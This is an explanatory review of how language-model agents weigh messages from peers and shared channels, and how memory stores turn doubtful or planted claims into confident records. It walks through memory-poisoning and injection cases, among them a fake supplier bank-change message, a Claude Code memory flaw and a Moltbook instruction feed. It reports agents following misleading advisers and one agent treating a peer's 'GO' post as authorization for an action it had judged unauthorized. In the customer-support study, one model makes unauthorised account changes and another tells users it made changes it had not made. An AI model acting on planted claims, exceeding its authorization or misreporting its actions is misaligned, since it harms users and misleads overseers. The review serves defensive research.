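# How language model agents separate trustworthy from suspicious messages before and after storing them in memory

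## How agents receive, store and use messages

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads some input, calls a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it reaches a goal or gives up. Many agents now also receive messages from other agents, called peers, and read shared channels where several parties can post, such as message boards, group chats and common files. The model keeps nothing from these exchanges after a session ends, so developers add a memory store, a set of records from which the software can retrieve items weeks later. These records are kept outside the model's context, which is the text it can draw on at a given moment.

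Agents can do much better with a good memory store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an agent that managed its memory with one that had only a long context. But the store takes in whatever the agent has read, and some of that is wrong or dishonest. A stored claim can become a belief, which here means only that the agent states it as true or acts on it, and implies nothing about inner experience. The agent has to decide which messages to believe before it stores them, and often again afterwards.

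### A supplier changes its bank

A language model agent at a manufacturing company might order parts, match invoices to deliveries and pay them. Suppose someone posts a message in the company's shared supplier channel under the name of a long-standing supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The wording is ordinary, with no command to the model and no pressure to hurry. Companies do change banks, so the message may well be true, but if it is false and the agent acts on it, the next payment will go to a stranger.

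A message passes through six steps: arrival, judgement, writing to memory, consolidation, retrieval and action. Let $m = (c, s, k)$ be a message with content $c$, displayed sender $s$ and channel $k$, and let $M_t$ be the memory store at time $t$. The agent most needs to know whether $c$ is true and whether $s$ really wrote it, but $m$ contains neither fact.

When $m$ arrives, the software puts it into the model's context. The agent may have opened the channel to look for something, or a scheduled check may have opened it with nobody watching. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sketches an example of a scheduled check. An assistant reads its owner's email in the background and finds a recommendation for a particular software version. Days later the owner, who never saw the email, asks for a deployment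 and gets that version.

Judgement is a function $J(m, M_t)$ with three possible results. The agent can accept the message, reject it or quarantine it. A quarantined message is kept apart from trusted memory and cannot guide any action until a check has cleared it. In *Position*, He, Xing and colleagues (2026) review systems in which several agents cooperate and observe that most frameworks let an agent act on the messages it receives without verifying them.

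If the message gets through, the agent writes a record of it to the store. A careful record includes provenance: who sent the claim, where and when, and what has happened to it since. A careless one has only the account number. Consolidation usually comes later, when the model condenses raw notes into shorter ones. Du treats writing and consolidation as a single update,

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),$$

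where $x_t$ is the current input, $a_t$ the agent's action, $o_t$ the feedback from its environment and $r_t$ any reward signal. $U$ does a good deal more than append. In a well-designed system it summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. For the purchasing agent, a month of notes on the supplier might shrink to one line with a contact name, the payment terms and the new account number. The fact that the number came from a post in a shared channel may not survive the edit.

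Three weeks on, an invoice arrives. Call it $x$. The retrieval function $R(M, x)$ picks out the stored records that bear on $x$, typically by similarity of meaning, by shared keywords or by both. A note about the supplier's bank account matches an invoice from that supplier very well, and it would match just as well if it were false. The action is then

$$a = \pi(x, R(M, x), g),$$

where $\pi$ is the model with its standing instructions and $g$ its goals. The model has an invoice, an account number from its own memory and the goal of paying on time, so it pays.

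The payment leaves a record too. Next month, retrieval may turn up both the note and the payment, and the note will seem to have a precedent. Du describes the general loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, which then shapes its later decisions, so one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, also cover two later stages, sharing stored items with other agents and removing bad ones.

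### Instructions, claims and suspicion

Much of the work on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which someone writes text in the agent's input to make it follow an outsider's instructions. The bank message instead makes a factual claim. The natural check on an instruction is whether the sender has the authority to give it, and a developer can even have the agent treat nothing in a shared channel as an order. But the agent cannot disregard every factual claim in the channel, because it reads the channel to learn facts.

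But a claim can have the same effect as an instruction. The purchasing agent already has a standing order to pay invoices, so a message can direct a payment just by stating which account to use.

Tools that look for injected instructions do little against false statements that contain no instructions. The attack in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) uses three false statements for each question, written plainly in the style of ordinary conversation, with timestamps in the same form as those on genuine records. According to the paper, no feature of vocabulary, structure or style separates them from true memories. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether instruction-like text in a retrieved passage conflicts with the user's query. A fluent passage that gives the wrong number of episodes for a television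 season contains no instruction-like text, and the detector cannot check the number.

A message is suspicious if the agent's evidence gives it reason not to rely on the message yet, whether or not the message is true. The planted statements in *Utility Under Attack* were false but looked entirely normal. The bank message is suspicious even if every digit is correct, because the only support for the new account is the message itself and a wrong payment is hard to recover.

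### Four kinds of sender

Suppose the agent does hold the message back. What it ought to check depends on who is behind it.

If the supplier is honest and right, a check can only confirm the message. Speed then matters most, because a payment to a closed account will fail and the supplier will have to wait for its money.

The supplier may also be honest but mistaken. A clerk may have mistyped a digit, or the supplier's agent may have passed on an old record. Verifying the sender's identity or looking for signs of deception won't reveal the error, because the sender is who it appears to be and isn't trying to deceive. The agent has to compare the content with something else, such as the bank's check that the account number matches the account name. Asking the sender to look again may be enough.

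Asking the sender to confirm a message does not expose a deliberate lie. A supplier's employee who wants to divert payments to a private account will pass the identity check and confidently repeat the account number. The agent needs corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the original sender. The sender's past conduct also offers some guidance, but a liar who has never been caught will have a clean record.

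The last possibility is that someone else is using the supplier's name or account. If an outsider has only copied the name, a digital signature or a login requirement will expose the fraud. If the outsider controls the supplier's real account or agent, the credentials are genuine and the supplier's years of good conduct make the intruder look trustworthy. The useful check is to confirm the message through a channel the intruder does not control, such as a telephone number the company had on file before the message came. He et al. expect attacks on agents' identities to become more feasible as agents from different organisations connect through common protocols, and they list weak authentication and fake credentials among the ways such attacks could happen.

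An agent cannot tell from the message alone whether false information is a mistake, a lie or the work of an impostor. These cases can also combine, as when an honest peer relays a lie it picked up elsewhere. The cause matters again after the check, when the agent decides how far to trust the supplier next time. A lie is strong evidence against the supplier, while a typing error is only weak evidence. A message from an impostor who copied the supplier's name is no evidence about the supplier's honesty.

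### The two errors of a filter

Any filter at the judgement step can let a false message into the store or keep a sound one out. Write $\beta$ for the miss rate, the share of false messages that get through, and $\alpha$ for the false alarm rate, the share of sound messages that the filter marks as suspicious. If a fraction $p$ of all messages is false, if each stored falsehood costs $C_F$, and if each sound message held back costs $C_S$, the expected cost per message is

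$$p\,\beta\,C_F + (1-p)\,\alpha\,C_S.$$

A filter's miss rate and false alarm rate have to be considered together, because a filter that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. How rare false messages are also matters. If ten in every thousand supplier messages are false, a filter that catches nine of them with a false alarm rate of 5% will also mark about 50 of the 990 sound messages. If an agent then deleted every marked message, roughly five out of six of the messages it deleted would be sound.

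Quarantine lowers $C_S$ because the agent doesn't lose the sound message, although the message is delayed and somebody has to check it. Holding back a supplier's genuine notice that it has changed banks is still strictly a false alarm, though few accountants would call it a mistake. Lin and colleagues include access to legitimate memory among their four security objectives, and they note that aggressive filtering can reduce it. An attacker might welcome a filter that discards the supplier's real notices.

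### Memory poisoning and prompt injection

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. The term overlaps with "prompt injection" because it describes where the content ends up, while "prompt injection" describes the kind of text. An injected command can target the memory store, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injections, has a separate category for those that request a lasting change to what the agent retains. A false claim can also poison the store without containing a command. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a related distinction between content in stored memory and content in the current thread.

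In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the security specialist David Kasabji explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted fact may resurface weeks later in a conversation where the attacker has no part. The defender therefore has no payment to stop when the bank message arrives, and no message to inspect when the payment falls due. Lin and colleagues note that, in delayed attacks generally, a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot observe both the original message and its later effect. They add that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour before any single entry triggers a safety classifier.

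OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning among the ten most critical risks to agentic applications, as entry ASI06. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help and approved the installation of some packages. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and global settings, where it could shape the agent's behaviour in other projects and after restarts. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. The co-lead thinks the fix was right but that the problem extends far beyond one product.

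### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Two real settings illustrate the six steps. The first is OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that run continuously on the owner's machine and connect to services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It stores memory in plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, a file of lasting facts loads at the start of each session, dated notes hold the day's observations, and a background process condenses useful notes into the lasting file. A scheduled check, which earlier versions called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention. In the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues tested, this check ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, mostly out of the owner's sight. They measured how often false posts the agent read during the check ended up in lasting memory.

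OpenClaw has since made the heartbeat an ordinary scheduled job, though its *Heartbeat migration* still places the default check in the agent's main conversation. Background consolidation now leaves out items labelled "untrusted", but OpenClaw acknowledges that a tool with the necessary access can still write to the memory files directly.

Moltbook is a message board for agents, many of them built on OpenClaw. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it that March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic communities, vote on each other's posts and earn a reputation score called karma. The site reported over 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks, but far fewer wrote anything. *Form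 Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.3 million posts, collected over 40 days, by about 120,000 authors. The content included manipulation and leaked credentials (API keys and login tokens, which let software into online services). An OpenClaw agent joins by installing a file that directs it to fetch and follow further instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes, so the same site supplies both instructions and other agents' claims. Many of the agents that read the board also work as personal assistants or programming tools, and they can use claims from the board in that work.

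## Why agents accept false messages

Once a message is in the model's context, the model reads it and the sender's name as text, in one sequence with the task, the standing instructions and anything that retrieval has added. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that a language model has no built-in concept of another agent, so every multi-agent framework turns other agents' output into text in a prompt.

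An agent without a filter never makes the judgement $J(m, M_t)$ as a separate step. The model produces its next output from everything in the context, and its training determines how strongly a message of a given kind influences that output. The model may compare the message's claim with other evidence along the way, but nothing requires it to, and the software receives no verdict it could use to block the message.

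Researchers can still measure a message's influence by changing the message, keeping the task the same and counting how often the agent's choice changes. Trust here means how much a message influences what the agent does. In the experiments below, the agent has no lasting memory store, so researchers can measure its initial judgement of a message separately from the later effects of storage.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

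In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six frontier models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked through tasks as an agent while GPT-5, as its adviser, sent it a message at every move. The adviser saw what the agent saw and also had the right answer. It had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it by steering it away from the best choice or towards the worst one. The agent knew only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser.

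The researchers built three environments, mostly from real material. In web navigation, the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game, and some pages lead to viruses. In online commerce, it picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a scam that Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji later took down. In code merging, it chooses among four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixes a security flaw, and the agent cannot run the code to find out which.

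| Environment | Tasks | Solved with no adviser | With misleading advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Misleading advice lowered performance by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In online commerce, misled agents found the best of four listings slightly less often than the 25% expected from choosing at random. On these averages, an agent that listens to advisers does better than one with no adviser only if fewer than about a third of advisers are misleading.

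Being good at a task did little to protect a model from bad advice. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved all four web tasks alone but only one with a misleading adviser. Across models and environments, Robinson and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a model did alone and how well it did with bad advice. Models that followed bad advice also did not always benefit from good advice. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.3 points on average from the helpful adviser, and in online commerce it did worse with the adviser than alone.

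The misleading messages could use true facts. One task offered four classic cars, including a convertible priced far below the others. The helpful adviser treated the low price as a reason for caution, while the misleading adviser presented it as a saving. Both described the price accurately, so fact-checking the messages would not have exposed the misleading one.

The test had only 24 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to zero in web navigation, the largest in the study, amounts to three tasks, because each task there is worth 25 points. The size of any one model's drop could easily change with a new set of websites. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because scores fell under misleading advice in all eighteen combinations of model and environment. An additional test on ten box-pushing puzzles showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Scores fell by 20 points on average,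 but two of the six models did not get worse. The misleading adviser was also unusually capable, because it always knew the right answer and gave advice at every move, which few people posting on a message board could do.

### Misplaced trust or poor judgement

An agent might follow bad advice because it can't tell that the advice is bad, or it might recognize that and follow the advice anyway. To find out which, Robinson and colleagues reran the tasks and asked each model to rate the adviser's recommended action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible progress). The models gave their ratings before seeing the action's result.

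The average rating was −0.473 for actions that a misleading adviser wanted and +0.537 for those that a helpful adviser wanted. All six models rated the harmful actions below zero on average and the helpful ones above it. The models could therefore make a fair assessment when asked, but during the ordinary task they acted as if they had not made one. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail more because they naively trust the adviser than because they cannot evaluate the advice. They also built a system that turns such ratings into a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness.

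The effect of a simple warning supports the researchers' interpretation. They added two sentences to the agent's instructions, saying that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was right. Performance under misleading advice rose by 18.1 points, a little under half of the drop that the bad advice had caused. The warning contained no information about websites, cars or code, so it would not have helped a model that couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

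The evidence that misplaced trust causes these failures is incomplete. In code merging, the warning gained 0.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models' ratings of harmful actions were also closest to neutral there, at −0.323, so they may often have been unsure which patch was bad. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good actions from harmful ones most sharply in its ratings and also lost the least to misleading advice, as one would expect if ability mattered too. Average ratings can also hide many cases in which a model rated a bad action highly. Misplaced trust looks like the larger cause in the web and shopping tasks, but in code merging, limited ability may matter nearly as much.

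The warning made agents less willing to listen to good advisers as well as bad ones. With a helpful adviser, warned agents scored about 75%, which was 15.6 points lower than unwarned agents and only slightly above the 71% agents scored with no adviser.

### A record of agreement

The agents in *Under the Influence* knew nothing about their adviser's past, but agents that deal with the same peers for weeks can use those peers' track records. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tests how models do this. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz contest. It first records a model's own answer to each question, then shows the model a history of earlier rounds and repeats the question with answers from several peers. The peers may repeat the model's answer or oppose it. If the model was right, an opposing peer gives either the most plausible wrong answer or the least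 plausible one. If the model was wrong, an opposing peer gives either another wrong answer or the correct one.

The history sets each peer's "trust level", from 0% to 100%. This is how often the peer agreed with the model in earlier rounds, whether or not either was right. A peer that gave all the same answers as the model, including its mistakes, would have a trust level of 100%. KAIROS therefore tests whether models rely more on peers that have agreed with them, rather than on peers that have been accurate.

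Language models rely more on peers that have agreed with them before. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept 67.5% of its right answers when peers that had never agreed with it proposed a plausible wrong one, but only 54.0% when the peers had always agreed with it. For the least plausible wrong answer, the share fell from 73.6% to 51.2%, so among peers that had always agreed, an implausible answer did at least as much damage as a plausible one. The benefit of this reliance was smaller. When the peers had the correct answer and the model did not, a record of full agreement raised the share of errors that the model corrected from 67.1% to 72.5%. A malicious peer could exploit this reliance by agreeing with the model for a while before proposing a wrong answer.

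Song and colleagues use two rates to work out the net effect of listening to peers. Resistance, $R$, is the share of originally right answers that the model keeps. Utility, $U$, is the share of originally wrong answers that it corrects. If a model alone is right on a fraction $p_c$ of the questions, then exposure to peers changes its accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-p_c)\,U - p_c\,(1-R).$$

The first term counts the wrong answers that the models corrected after contact with peers, and the second counts the correct answers that they changed to wrong ones. The second term was usually larger in the experiments, so contact with peers made the models less accurate overall.

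Song and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates several answers to a question and is trained to favor those that score above the group's average. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, GRPO raised accuracy by 12.3% when models answered alone and by 16.4% when they answered among peers. But the gap between the two settings was often wider than in the untrained models, which the researchers describe as a loss of robustness to social influence. Their most accurate setup scored 65.6% alone and 60.7% among peers.

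Resistance in the narrow sense, the share of right answers kept, stayed within about one point of its original level after GRPO, so better training on the questions had not taught the models much about when to ignore a peer. Having more right answers to lose probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. If models keep 75% of their right answers ($R = 0.75$) and correct 25% of their wrong ones ($U = 0.25$), a model that is right on half the questions loses as many answers as it gains, while a model that is right on 65% of them drops by 7.5 points. Including peers' messages in the training examples improved the larger models' robustness by about 4%, but made the smallest models about 4% worse. The study tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and current frontier models may behave differently.

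Ordinary fine-tuning, for its part, made the models more pliable. It cut resistance by about 16 points and raised utility by under 7.

### Numbers, labels and credentials

A peer can be given a label in one line, without the many rounds it takes to build a record. Soffer and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models on nine sets of questions, with seven scripted peers who gave wrong answers. The peers gave only the letter of their chosen option, with no arguments, so they could influence the model only through their number and apparent identity.

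Each trial began with the model answering alone, and only questions that it got right went forward. The model then saw the question afresh, with the peers' answers above it. The measure is

$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the model adopts the majority's wrong answer}}{\text{all scored trials}}.$$

A trial is scored if the model answered the question correctly alone and then gave any valid answer. If the model switches to a wrong answer other than the group's, the trial counts in the denominator but not the numerator, so the rate measures how often the model follows the group and excludes errors from confusion.

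The models conformed in 13.3% of trials when no one had a group label. People conformed in 32% of trials in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, where they judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all chosen the same wrong line. The models were then told which group they and their peers belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or just "Blue" and "Green". The table compares the averages with results from Asch and from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, who repeated the line test with group identities.

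| Peers giving the wrong answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, no group labels | 13.3% | 32% |
| All seven, from the subject's own group | 16.7% | 58% |
| All seven, from another group | 7.6% | 8% |
| All but one, no group labels | 14.1% | 5.5% |

In the first row, the models look more independent than people, but the comparison is only approximate. Asch's task is trivial for a person with normal eyesight. On a text version of it, five of the twelve models conformed more often than people did (32%). Models also conformed most on the types of questions they found hardest, and those are the questions on which an agent has most reason to consult its peers.

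Group labels affect models in the same direction as people, but the effects are weaker for a model's own group. The strangest result came from meaningless colour labels, where conformity to a wrong majority of the other colour was only 4.2%, lower than for any other label. The models were discounting these peers because of a label that carried no information, so they would presumably have discounted correct answers too. By contrast, they followed human majorities in 11.8% of trials, not significantly less than unlabelled peers, and fellow AI systems in 17.4%.

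The last row shows a difference between people and models. Human subjects almost stop conforming when one other person gives the right answer, but one correct peer made no difference to the models on average. The four largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters, did conform slightly less when a peer dissented. The smaller ones kept giving the wrong answer until the correct peers neared or reached a majority. Group labels could even make a correct peer increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the single correct peer came from the other one. This is a concern for developers who plan to protect an agent by showing it a second opinion, since that opinion may well come from another company's model.

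Credentials had a stronger effect than group membership. Soffer and colleagues labelled some peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited, supported only by a statement in the prompt. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, the conformity rate was 19.6% for a wrong majority with the credential and 6.2% for one without it. In a further comparison, the rate was 23.5% for the credentialed majority. Adding one correct peer who lacked the credential raised it to 35.8%, the highest in the study and above the rate Asch found in humans.

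An agent can also accept authorization from a peer that has no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that, during a security evaluation in July 2026, paused before an action it had reasoned was unauthorized. When a peer posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated the post as authorization and went ahead. Other agents that read the board declined to take part.

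Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic conformity rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Many agents already reason by default, so the figures for quick answers probably overstate how easily a vote without arguments would sway them. However, the tested models come from older families (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen2.5), and their scripted peers never argued. The adviser in *Under the Influence* gave reasons with every message and swayed far stronger models much more. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the reasons from the effects of other differences between the two experiments.

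The two teams also disagree about where the trust comes from. Robinson and colleagues suspect training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like and can teach a model to agree with whoever is speaking. Soffer and colleagues think this explains agreement with users but is a poor explanation for agreement with peers. Training doesn't reward the model for a peer's approval, and a general tendency to please wouldn't explain why it agrees less with "Green" than with an unlabelled stranger. They think the training text is a likelier source, since it contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. Their objection is a good one for group labels, but it applies less to a single adviser who addresses the agent directly, much as a user would. Neither team tested its explanation by training a model differently.

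### Telling corrections from manipulation

An agent that ignored everyone would get a top score on most of these tests. The conformity study, for instance, scores only questions that the model has already answered correctly, so changing its answer is always wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure both whether a model resists false claims and whether it accepts valid corrections. The pressure in that study came from simulated users instead of other agents, so the exact rates may not apply to messages between agents, but the method does, because in both cases the agent has to decide whether to change its answer.

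The experiment used questions that a model answered the same way every time, split into those it got right and those it got wrong. A user challenged the answers in both sets with matching wording, pushing a wrong answer where the model had been right and the right answer where it had been wrong. Let $F$ be the share of wrong challenges the model yields to, and $H$ the share of right challenges it yields to. In terms of the filter described earlier, $F$ is the miss rate $\beta$, and $1-H$ is the false alarm rate $\alpha$.

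From these two rates the researchers calculate two quantities that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how much more readily the model yields to a user who is right than to one who is wrong. Bias, $c$, measures its general reluctance to yield, and a negative value means that it yields easily. A model that gives in to everyone at the same rate has a $d'$ of zero, and so does one that refuses everyone at the same rate.

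The seven models differed widely. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro yielded to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations and had a $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a $d'$ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B yielded in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. It abandoned a right answer only 4% of the time when a user just asked it to double-check, so the user's disagreement was what caused it to yield.

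Only one model yielded to the user more often as the wording grew harsher, and the two GPT-6 models yielded less often. Naming a source had more effect. In some conversations the user cited a textbook without saying what was in it, and the model could not look it up. The textbook was real if the user was right and invented if the user was wrong. These citations made five of the seven models more likely to yield than plain disagreement did, and they made four of the seven worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

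Basta and colleagues then tested three models with an instruction to revise only on evidence. It told the model to recheck its answer when a user made an unsupported claim, and to change the answer only for a fact or argument that survived the check. Under claims of authority, Llama's rate of yielding to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. From those rounded rates, $c$ moves from about −2.1 to +0.8, a large shift towards not yielding, while $d'$ rises only from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even that gain is uncertain, because $d'$ is unreliable when both rates are near 100%, as they were before the instruction. Across all the kinds of pressure, only Llama's discrimination improved, and the clear gain was against citations. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to yield to anyone, with no improvement in discrimination, and the smallest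 Ministral model barely changed.

Whether the instruction helps Llama depends on how many challenges are wrong. If conceding to a wrong challenge is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the instruction reduces total harm only when more than about 41% of challenges are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, a mistaken concession has to be about 70 times as harmful as a rejected correction for the instruction to reduce total harm. A mistaken concession might well be that harmful if it diverts a supplier payment, but not if it only results in a wrong delivery date.

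A stubborn agent also holds on to its first belief when that belief is wrong. If a clerk at the supplier mistyped the account number and writes again to fix it, an agent that rejects corrections will keep paying the wrong account. If an attacker sent the first message, the agent will reject the real supplier's protest, which could have undone the damage.

The same models did far better in a second study, which gave them reliable evidence to check. They acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Unverified users claimed authority, cited sources and repeated themselves. Five of the seven models, including the easily persuaded Llama, never made the change for an unverified user, and they still acted on at least 98% of verified requests. This task was easier because the policy stated the rule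 and the system confirmed who was verified, but the other two models still failed. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified users and told a fifth of them that it had made a change when it had not.

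## How storage turns doubtful messages into confident memories

In those experiments, the agent could read the original message and the sender's name when it made its choice. An agent with a memory store may decide weeks later, using only the stored record. If the sender wrote "I heard" or "probably", those words can make the agent cautious only if the record includes them.

Suppose a colleague mentions in the company chat that, according to someone in sales, the supplier may be moving to a new bank. The message contains a claim, a degree of certainty (it may happen) and a secondhand source (someone in sales). Memory software typically has a language model extract lasting facts from a conversation as short statements that make sense on their own. The model keeps the claim, because later tasks will need it, but often treats the uncertainty and the source as phrasing and drops them. It may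 also turn a phrase like "last week" into a calendar date, which makes the record more useful but also makes it look more official. When the software later merges this record with others, it starts from the statement that the supplier is changing banks, with no sign that this was ever uncertain.

### A rumour acquires a date

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) records a clear case of this in mem0, a product that gives agents a memory store. mem0 received a rumour that an employee called Alice had administrator access after a reorganisation. It stored a record describing a promotion in late July or early August 2026, although the rumour had mentioned no date.

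Kwon built a checker that compares each stored record with its source and flags changes such as lost hedges and attributions. mem0 wrote eight records from ten pieces of hearsay, and the checker flagged five of those records. It also wrongly flagged one of five records made from confident statements, so the true number of losses may be lower.

This kind of loss is common only when the original messages express doubt. In conversations that Kwon wrote to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 misleading records had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim. Of 29 misleading records extracted from real business emails, only 2 had. The other 27 contained claims that the model had invented or inferred. One email asked two people whether the logistics department could build a report, and the model recorded that they worked together in logistics. Kwon labelled all the emails alone, and a second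 pass matched the first on only 70% of the repeated items, so the difference between the two settings is more reliable than either figure.

Some records combine true statements into a false one. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 records that memory systems had written from long conversations. Between 17% and 21% went beyond what the conversations supported, even after a search of the earlier history for more evidence. In one conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. In the record, she was already building the academy with her friends' support.

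Liu and Zhao also measured how often repeated rewriting changed an event's recorded status as planned, uncertain or completed. With Gemma-4-31B as the writer, the rate rose from 15.8% at the first extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round of rewriting. With Qwen3-30B, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. The set of records also changed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. Repeated rewriting can cause problems even when the source material is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), some agents that kept condensing their records of correctly solved tasks ended up doing worse than the same agents with no memory.

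### Granting access from memory

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how an agent acts on a stored record that no longer shows the original claim was doubtful. The agent controls access to a company's resources, and users rank as viewer, editor, admin or owner. For each request, the agent can grant access, deny it or escalate the decision to someone else. Alice is a viewer, but a message claims that she has become an admin. Memory software stores the claim, and in a later session the agent uses the stored record to decide on Alice's requests. Kwon tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

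The experiment compared mem0 and LangMem, two products that rewrite conversations as facts, with a control that stored each message word for word. Both products stored the claim as a plain fact in all ten of their trials, and the control never did. With the mem0 record, all five models granted every request that a real admin could have made.

The 100% figure measures only the loss of the source, although Kwon presents the result as a hedged remark turning into a confident fact. A record counted as a plain fact if it contained no attribution, such as "said" or "user". The control put a speaker label on every message, so it was almost certain to pass. The original message mentioned the promotion in passing but stated it outright, so it was casual rather than doubtful.

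Kwon also counted records that contained no sign of uncertainty. mem0 produced such records for at least four out of five phrasings of the message with each of the four language models used for extraction. But the phrasings in the paper's appendix contain no words such as "probably" or "reportedly" that mem0 could have removed.

A small test of Zep, which stores memories as a graph of dated facts, provides better evidence on explicit doubt. Zep stored a rumoured promotion as fact for 11 of 12 people and dropped the source of an attributed claim for all 12. It never stored a claim containing "probably" as fact. Zep also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle check them.

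Storing the exact words of messages helped only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then made no unauthorised grants. The other four models made them on 72% of requests, the same rate as with mem0.

The problem can also arise when nobody lies. In another test, mem0 and LangMem processed conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion early on, when it was true. When the conversation later reported that the company had reversed the promotion, both products updated the record, and the agent made no unauthorised grants. When the reversal happened outside the conversation, both kept the old promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

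### Confident wording and weak sources

Rewriting a message can remove both its source and any doubt about it. To find out which loss matters more, Kwon skipped the memory software and put seven wordings of the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's prompt. The table gives the share of 72 requests that each model granted without authorisation. The maximum of 81% reflects the mix of requests.

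| Form of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributed to a user who "thinks" so | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
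| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents responded strongly to how confidently a claim was worded but hardly at all to its stated source. Attributing a flat claim to an ordinary user made only Haiku much more cautious, so naming a weak source is poor protection when the wording sounds certain. The table cannot show whether an official source makes a claim more persuasive, because the flat claim already had the maximum effect without one.

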